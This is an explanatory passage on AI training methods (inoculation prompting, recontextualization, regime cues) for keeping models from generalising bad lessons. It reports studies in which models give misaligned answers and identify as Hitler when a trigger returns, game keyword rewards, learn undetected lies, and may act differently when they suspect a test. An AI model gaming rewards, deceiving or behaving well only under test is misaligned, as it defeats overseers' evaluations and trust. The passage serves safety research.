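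A model trained to write flawed code without being asked for it might learn that it is the kind of assistant that writes flawed code. If the prompt asks for flawed code, the model is following an instruction when it writes it, so training is less likely to change how the model behaves in general.

Dubiński and colleagues tested an inoculation prompt with training data that leads models to identify as Hitler. The prompt told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. After training, no model identified as Hitler when it had no system prompt. The models gave misaligned answers to other questions 2% of the time, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation.

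However, when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the models identified as Hitler 90% of the time, and close paraphrases of the prompt also brought the behaviour back. Some other test prompts raised the rate of misaligned answers to 13%, slightly above the rate without inoculation. When the researchers used a different inoculation prompt, about adopting an unexpected character in roleplay, even a request to play a helpful, harmless and honest assistant made misaligned answers much more common.

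Training had given the models a regime cue, as intended, but the cue's boundaries were hard to control. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring the suppressed behaviour back more strongly when the model's internal activity resembles its activity under the inoculation prompt. Measuring this similarity could help developers find dangerous prompts before release. The finding also means that an ordinary request could set off the behaviour by accident. For example, a teacher's request for insecure code to show a class may closely resemble an inoculation prompt.

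*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to draw a cleaner boundary by marking quarantined environments with an invented word. Because the word never occurs in ordinary conversation, it should be hard to trigger by accident. But after the model was trained on risky advice, every tested prompt containing the word increased misalignment. Prompts stating that the model was not in quarantine, or replacing the word with English synonyms, often increased it too, although the effect varied widely between training runs. The model had learned to respond more to the word than to what the prompt said about it.

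### Recontextualization

Inoculation usually works with a fixed set of examples. *Recontextualization* adapts it to reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and a flawed reward may favour bad ones:

1. Have the model answer a prompt that discourages the bad behaviour, for instance by telling it to be honest.
2. Score the answer with the usual reward.
3. Replace the instruction with a more permissive one, such as an instruction to lie, and train the model on the same answer.

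When a training prompt tells the model to lie, rewarding an honest answer teaches it to be honest even under that instruction. If a dishonest answer earns a high reward by mistake, the model learns to be dishonest only when told to.

In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini was trained on a reward it could game, such as a simple check for keywords. Using the same prompt for answering and training increased gaming, whether the prompt encouraged it, discouraged it or didn't mention it. Gaming fell only when the training prompt was more permissive than the answering prompt. A general invitation to overfit to the scoring criteria worked better than a description of the exact cheat, so developers may not need to know exactly what is wrong with a reward. Making the training prompt less permissive than the answering prompt taught the model to cheat even when the reward was accurate.

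Recontextualization reduced deception in another experiment, but this result is less convincing than it first seemed. The reward came from a system whose lie detector caught 70% of lies, so training favoured undetected lies. The method's developers later found that a side effect of their training formula had limited how much the model could change. Random replacement prompts worked about as well.

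### The boundary can also keep good lessons in

Clearly marking training as artificial can keep its bad lessons from spreading, but it may also confine the good ones. It is useful if the marking limits a model's lying to the exercises, but if the model also learns to report its own mistakes only there, the safety training has failed, and tests with the same marking would not reveal this.

Results from recontextualization hint at this drawback. When the lie detector caught 95% of lies, ordinary training already taught the model to be more honest, cutting the deception rate from 11.2% to 4.4%. Recontextualization cut it only to 6.0%. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the model also earned less of the reward the designers wanted, 1.71 compared with 1.90. Some of the honesty it learned may have depended on the instruction to lie, though the change in training method could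 also explain the result. Recontextualized models were sometimes slightly worse at following instructions, perhaps because they were trained on so many answers that ignored the prompt.

Developers could mark only the tasks whose rewards they distrust, and make the rest look as much like ordinary use as possible. They would have to know which rewards are flawed, because a model could still generalize bad lessons from a flawed task left unmarked.

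*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) studies a way to weaken the boundary after inoculation training. The method restores the inoculation prompt and trains the model to give the same answers it gives without the prompt. Inoculation keeps the bad behaviour out of normal use, and the second stage is meant to extend normal behaviour to the marked setting. This makes sense only if the model's normal behaviour is already good.

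### Matching the method to the cue

Proxy cues call for varied training situations that separate the cue from the goal. If developers suspect a particular cue, they can build such situations, as researchers did by moving the coin in CoinRun. Tie training suits the many small, unlisted preferences about answers, provided that judges can recognise answers of equal quality. Realism does not help when the link between cue and goal is just as common in real use as in training, as with long answers and good ones.

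The easiest regime cues to deal with are those in the environment. Developers can replace fake file names and clumsy simulated users with material based on real work, or randomize these details over a range that includes realistic values.

Regime cues in the task itself are harder to remove, because an opportunity to sabotage safety research looks unusual in any setting. Developers therefore need the model to behave well even when it suspects a test. Training it on many kinds of decisions, along with the reasons for acting well, is more promising than further changes to the environment's surface details. Regime-blind training targets the same problem but isn't yet reliable.

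Open labels are best kept for tasks whose rewards developers know are flawed and can't easily fix, such as a coding task whose tests can be passed by cheating. They don't suit a task that teaches an agent to admit failure, because the agent needs to do that everywhere.
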